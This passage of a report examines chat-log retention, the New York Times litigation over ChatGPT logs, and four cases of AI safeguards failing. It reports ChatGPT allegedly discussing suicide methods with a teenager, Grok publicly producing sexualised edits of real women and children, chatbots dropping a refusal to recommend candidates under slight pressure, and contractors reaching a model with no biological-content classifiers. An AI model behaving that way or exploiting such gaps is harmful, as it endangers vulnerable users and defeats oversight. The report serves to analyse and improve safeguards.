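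Anthropic gives the clearest storage period for flagged chats, but that period applies to everything its automated systems flag, including their mistakes. In the earlier example of a product with 100 million messages a day, the first check wrongly flagged about 100,000 daily. If the company stored every flagged message for two years, it would hold about 73 million wrongly flagged messages at any time. If it started the two years only after a second check confirmed the flag, and the two checks erred independently, it would hold about 730,000.

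Anthropic keeps scores for seven years and text for two, so for up to five years it may hold a score that nobody can check against the conversation. Old scores can still show a pattern of behaviour or help measure a classifier, but they are weak grounds for punishing someone.

### The order to stop deleting

A court can override all of these retention periods. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles. The publishers in the case wanted ChatGPT's conversations as evidence of how often it reproduced their work.

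In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, refused to order OpenAI to preserve all its chat logs. She asked whether the company could set aside the chats users had asked it to delete, or anonymise them. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world, and by May it still hadn't told the court whether it would preserve those chats without an order. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, required OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

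OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order to retain deleted data covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most developers using the API. It didn't cover Enterprise and Edu customers, or developers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. When users of the covered versions deleted a chat that summer, it disappeared from the app, but OpenAI kept a copy.

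In a June 2025 court brief, OpenAI argued that users own their conversations and should be able to delete them. Its duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI said it still held a limited set of data from April to September, which only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

The publishers also sought chats that OpenAI had kept in the normal course of business. They first asked for a sample of 120 million and accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI drew the sample at random from chats dated December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It then objected to handing the chats over. In a December filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale could not be reconciled with the rule that evidence requests be proportionate.

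According to the National Law Review, Wang relied on three protections for users: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order limited how the publishers could use the material. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance (MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026)).

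Removing the identifying details caused another dispute. OpenAI's first version of the logs, in December 2025, had more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

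On 9 July the publishers, who filed as the News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and therefore had to replace more than a million of the 20 million sampled conversations. A processing error led to another 731,402 replacements. The publishers say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved web pages, the ones most likely to contain their articles. They also allege that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs into a form it couldn't search, and misled the court about its ability to search the rest.

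OpenAI rejects the news outlets' sanctions motion as an attempt to "rewrite history" and says it spent millions of dollars producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a partisan chronology with entries up to 30 October 2026, lists no ruling on the motion.

### What the law requires companies to log

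The EU AI Act's explicit logging rules cover only high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, and other articles require the companies that supply or use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A general chat assistant isn't high-risk merely because it answers questions, but a system that an employer built on the same model to rank job applicants could be.

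These rules don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For the uses listed above, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, indicates that some other high-risk rules won't apply until 2028.

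Other laws reach consumer chatbots without prescribing a full log of each answer:

- The statements of reasons that the Digital Services Act requires depend on a record of each decision. ChatGPT's auditors will also need evidence, and the Act requires OpenAI to keep the documents supporting its risk assessments for at least three years.
- In the United States, a provider that reports child sexual abuse material to NCMEC must preserve the contents of the report for a year.
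- A company can produce the yearly count of crisis referrals for California's SB 243 without keeping the conversations.

The GDPR, however, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. It also gives people a right to have their data erased in many situations. A company can still keep a safety log, but it has to justify each field and retention period.

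### Evidence against privacy

The best argument for keeping records is that the company otherwise controls the only evidence of its own mistakes. A banned user can't show that a classifier misread a story if the story has been deleted. Complete records can also protect people accused of crimes, as ChatGPT's missing replies might have done in the Brazilian farmer's case. The publishers make the same argument about courts, and their lawyer Steven Lieberman accuses OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence" in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, an Associated Press report carried by the Free Speech Center. A company that could delete its logs during a lawsuit would have reason to delete the damaging ones.

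Deleting conversations, on the other hand, protects users, because nobody can steal, leak or demand a record that no longer exists. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and debts, often because they believe they can delete the chat afterwards. The users whose chats went into the sample of 20 million had no part in the lawsuit. Pseudonyms and access rules reduce the danger, but they depend on the company continuing to behave well, and a court or a new owner can change the terms years later.

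A company can meet much of both arguments by basing how long it keeps a chat on whether it acted on it. If it blocked an answer, banned a user or reported someone to the police, it should keep the text until the time for appeals has passed. If it took no action, it can delete the text on request and keep only counts. The button for reporting an answer could also let the user keep that conversation available for review.

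This wouldn't have satisfied the publishers, because the evidence they wanted was in chats that no safety check had flagged. A company could preserve a random sample of those chats for future disputes, but it would have to either keep some that users had asked it to delete or leave them out and make the sample less representative.

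## Where have products with safeguards still failed?

Four cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough evidence to trace what went wrong. The evidence comes from a lawsuit, a count of public posts, a company's own disclosure and an outside test, so its strength varies a lot.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers at Edelson PC filed later, he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from letting his family see the danger he was in.

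The family also alleges that OpenAI detected the danger and didn't act on it. According to a passage of the lawsuit quoted by Tech Policy Press, OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI could stop such conversations and used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

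If those counts are right, even a product that acted only on scores above 90% would have had 23 chances to act. Grouping flags by account would probably have put this account near the top of a review queue, unless nearly all the high scores came in the last few hours.

The family also alleges a classifier error. Courthouse News reports that on the day he died, he uploaded a photograph showing preparations for suicide, and it scored 0% for self-harm risk. The conversation already contained months of warnings, and a check that assessed the photograph together with that history might have flagged the risk.

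In the amended complaint, the lawyers put much of the blame on changes to ChatGPT's written rules. The original rules required the model to refuse outright when users raised self-harm. The lawyers allege that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it instead to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation", and that in February 2025 the company took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The timing fits the lawyers' argument but doesn't prove it, since a worsening crisis could also have led him to write more.

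OpenAI denies responsibility for the teenager's death. In a November 2025 court filing covered in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT did not cause his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the product. According to Fortune (2025), the family says ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. Both accounts are arguments by parties to a lawsuit rather than court findings, and both could be accurate because he had thousands of chats.

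After the family sued, OpenAI admitted that some failures happen when "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* lists changes the company was considering, including one-click contact with emergency services or relatives and a network of licensed professionals.

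The parents wanted mandatory age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI has since introduced parental controls and age estimation, which is weaker than verification. Ending conversations automatically is harder to judge, because someone in crisis may need to keep talking. But if a product continues the conversation, it needs a way to bring in a person when repeated referrals have not helped.

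### Grok's pictures of real people

Elon Musk's chatbot Grok has its own account on the social network X. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that from late December 2025 users flooded the account with requests to edit real photographs of women and children to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. The Decoder dates the surge in requests to 31 December, after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made.

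The Grok website had an age check, but the Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found that it was a box to tick, with no proof required. X also deleted some posts, and on 4 January it publicly promised to act against illegal content. Five days later, the centre's analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make child sexual abuse material, and a third that kept sexual images of adults from being deleted.

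X first restricted the feature on 8 January and tightened the limits on 14 January. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, a brief news digest, lists four measures from that month: limiting the tools to paying users, adding technical barriers, blocking the feature where it was illegal, and banning edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Charging for access means fewer people can make such pictures, but it doesn't make any picture less harmful. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the standalone Grok app was apparently still undressing real people in images after X's later restrictions.

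The most widely quoted estimate of the scale comes from CCDH, the campaign group that tested ChatGPT's EU reporting form. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from more than 4.6 million images Grok had posted on X, and used AI to help classify them.

| Type of image | In the sample | Share | Estimated total |
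|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised, any age | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised, likely a child | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

Sampling error has little effect on the first total but gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 for the second. Classification errors could matter more. If the software wrongly put 0.1% of the other pictures in the child category, about 20 of the 101 pictures there would be mistakes, unless people checked them by hand.

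Particle.news notes that CCDH didn't assess whether the people shown had consented. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) therefore goes beyond the data in calling all three million images non-consensual. Conger and colleagues give a narrower figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Both counts cover only public posts, so they leave out images people made privately.

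Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened inquiries, and The Decoder reports that X then expanded its restrictions. The 48-hour removal rule in force in the United States since May can help an individual victim, but Grok was producing about 190 sexualised images a minute, too many for removal on request to keep up with. Minnesota's contested ban on nudification tools aims to prevent such images from being made.

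The main fault was the product's design. It let anyone alter a stranger's photograph and publish the result in one step, and the ban on editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothes came only after the damage was done. OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-4o and banned editing photographs of children early on.

### Anthropic's contractor traffic

For eleven months, Anthropic's weapons classifiers weren't running on one part of the company's traffic, while testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past them.

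The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that until April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not cover the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. The company had first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report on 14 August. The contractors were paid workers rather than consumers, but a consumer product could have the same fault.

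The cause was a flag that Anthropic intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received nothing from this traffic. An exemption like that makes sense for a few trusted researchers who need to study dangerous answers, but much less for 50,000 people whom outside vendors had vetted, often poorly. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer (someone paid to try to make the model misbehave).

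The Next Web doesn't explain how Anthropic noticed the gap. That same month, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had used a flaw to get an API key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. The contractors could use it for about two weeks with no classifiers blocking biological content. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

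To look for harm from the eleven-month gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming.
- 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

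That is reassuring but leaves some doubt. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, about 35 of the 378 could still be bad even though the search found nothing in those 30. Anthropic thinks an attacker could have taken a red-teaming job, which would have given them an excuse for asking dangerous questions. The search covered what people wrote, not Claude's replies, and Anthropic's research found that a classifier can detect some attacks only when it reads both.

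Anthropic raised its assessment of this risk from "very low" to "low" because its February report hadn't considered the contractor platforms. It also concluded there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) agrees that this is the right concern, and suggests that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there would be a good chance they had found a way around them rather than a jailbreak.

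Comparing the number of exchanges the models answered each day with the number the classifiers scored could have exposed the gap within days. The contractors averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, so the difference would have been large. A company can also write a harmless test message that the classifier should always block, send it through every route each day, and raise an alarm if the model answers it.

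### Wrong answers about voting

On 2 November 2026, the day before the US midterm elections, the broadcaster NPR reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates (McQue, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the two tests behind the story.

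In the larger test, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, the consultancy Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven AI products. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones.

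Anthropic replied that the testers had done part of the testing through its developer API, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The testers said they had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. The news reports don't give the size of this internal comparison.

Anthropic's objection is stronger for some safeguards than for others. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Claude's elections data integration* (2026) describes a banner on Claude.ai that directs people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. Someone testing the API wouldn't see the banner. But the banner doesn't correct a wrong date in the answer beside it, so the web and API answers could be equally inaccurate even when the banner works.

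A lack of web searches doesn't fully explain the errors either. In Anthropic's (2026) tests on more than 600 midterm prompts, two earlier models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. If the October models searched as often, answers written without a search could account for at most about 8 errors per 100 answers, far below the error rate of one in three. The remaining errors would have come from answers that used the web, unless the testers' API setup left search switched off.

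A more direct remedy is to take dates and polling places from a maintained database. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in mid-October that it would do this with the nonprofit Democracy Works. ChatGPT had a similar feature running by 20 October, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). The October error rates may therefore include answers from both before and after these changes.

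In its own, smaller test, NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first. The testers, posing as liberal and conservative voters, got past most of the refusals by writing that they were in a hurry. Within two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini had listed candidates for them. The chatbots that gave in stopped applying a rule they had just followed, which is a different failure from giving wrong deadlines.

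OpenAI objected that the experiment set out to provoke a particular response and didn't represent ordinary use. Anthropic said that Claude's lists responded to criteria in the prompts, and that it had recently updated the default instructions on Claude.ai. It added that requests for voting advice made up only about 0.01% of US conversations in late September. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, so that figure is about 25 conversations at most.

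Elections and voting rose from 0.51% of US conversations in the earlier analysis to more than 5% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People were much more likely to ask for help choosing in judicial races and ballot measures, where they probably had less other information. The September figure is therefore a poor guide to how often people wanted advice close to the vote.

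### Were the safeguards built in?

The table applies the four tests of a built-in safeguard given at the start of the report. The Raine entries are based on the two sides' claims.

| Case | Did every route pass the check? | Did a flag lead to action? | Was there a designed response? | Could someone reconstruct the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | Apparently, for text and images | Allegedly no interruption or human review | Crisis referrals, though how consistently is disputed | At least partly, since the family could count flags |
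| Grok | No, the app lagged behind X | Some deletions, which users could evade | Little before the January restrictions | Outsiders could count only public posts |
| Anthropic's contractors | No | No, the flag disabled blocking | None on this route | Only by rereading transcripts |
| Election answers | The banner covered Claude.ai, not the API | The banner left the answer unchanged | A link to TurboVote | The published results don't show which safeguards ran |

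A better classifier would have made no difference to Anthropic's contractor traffic, because it wouldn't have been running on it. It would have done little to protect voters from wrong registration deadlines, because a classifier can't detect a wrong date without a current list of dates. Better detection of children could have stopped some of the worst pictures from Grok. For pictures of adults, xAI first needed to prohibit the edits and be willing to enforce that rule on every version of the product.

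The Raine case is less clear-cut. On the family's figures, the existing classifier had already flagged enough to justify action, although a better one might also have recognised the last photograph. The 377 flags look decisive in hindsight because they all concern one boy who died. But if most flags across ChatGPT's users were false alarms, interrupting every flagged conversation would have cut off many people who were in no danger. A more precise classifier would have made a firm response easier to justify, as would a rule based on repeated flags from one account.

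### How far the cases generalise

These four cases can't show how often safeguards fail or which kind of failure is most common. One became public because a family sued, one because the pictures were on a social network, one because a company chose to disclose its mistake, and one because testers looked for failures. If a classifier misses a dangerous message in a private chat and nobody complains, there is usually no case to study, so ordinary classifier errors are probably more common than these cases suggest.

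The examples in this section also depend on which companies disclose their failures. Anthropic appears here partly because it published its mistake. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, but those companies may have similar gaps.

The election result is the best supported by other sources. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in the spring and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections. Two separate tests have therefore found frequent errors across several companies' products, so a fault in a single interface is unlikely to explain all of them. The tests used different questions, so the difference between 36% and 13.9% doesn't show that chatbots improved by October.

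Each of the other three cases shows that a particular failure can happen, which is enough reason to look for it elsewhere. Tumbler Ridge was a different kind of failure, in which the classifier and the reviewers both flagged a dangerous user but the company didn't call the police. A developer can check for missing routes and ignored flags without knowing how common they are, and both checks take far less work than training a new classifier.
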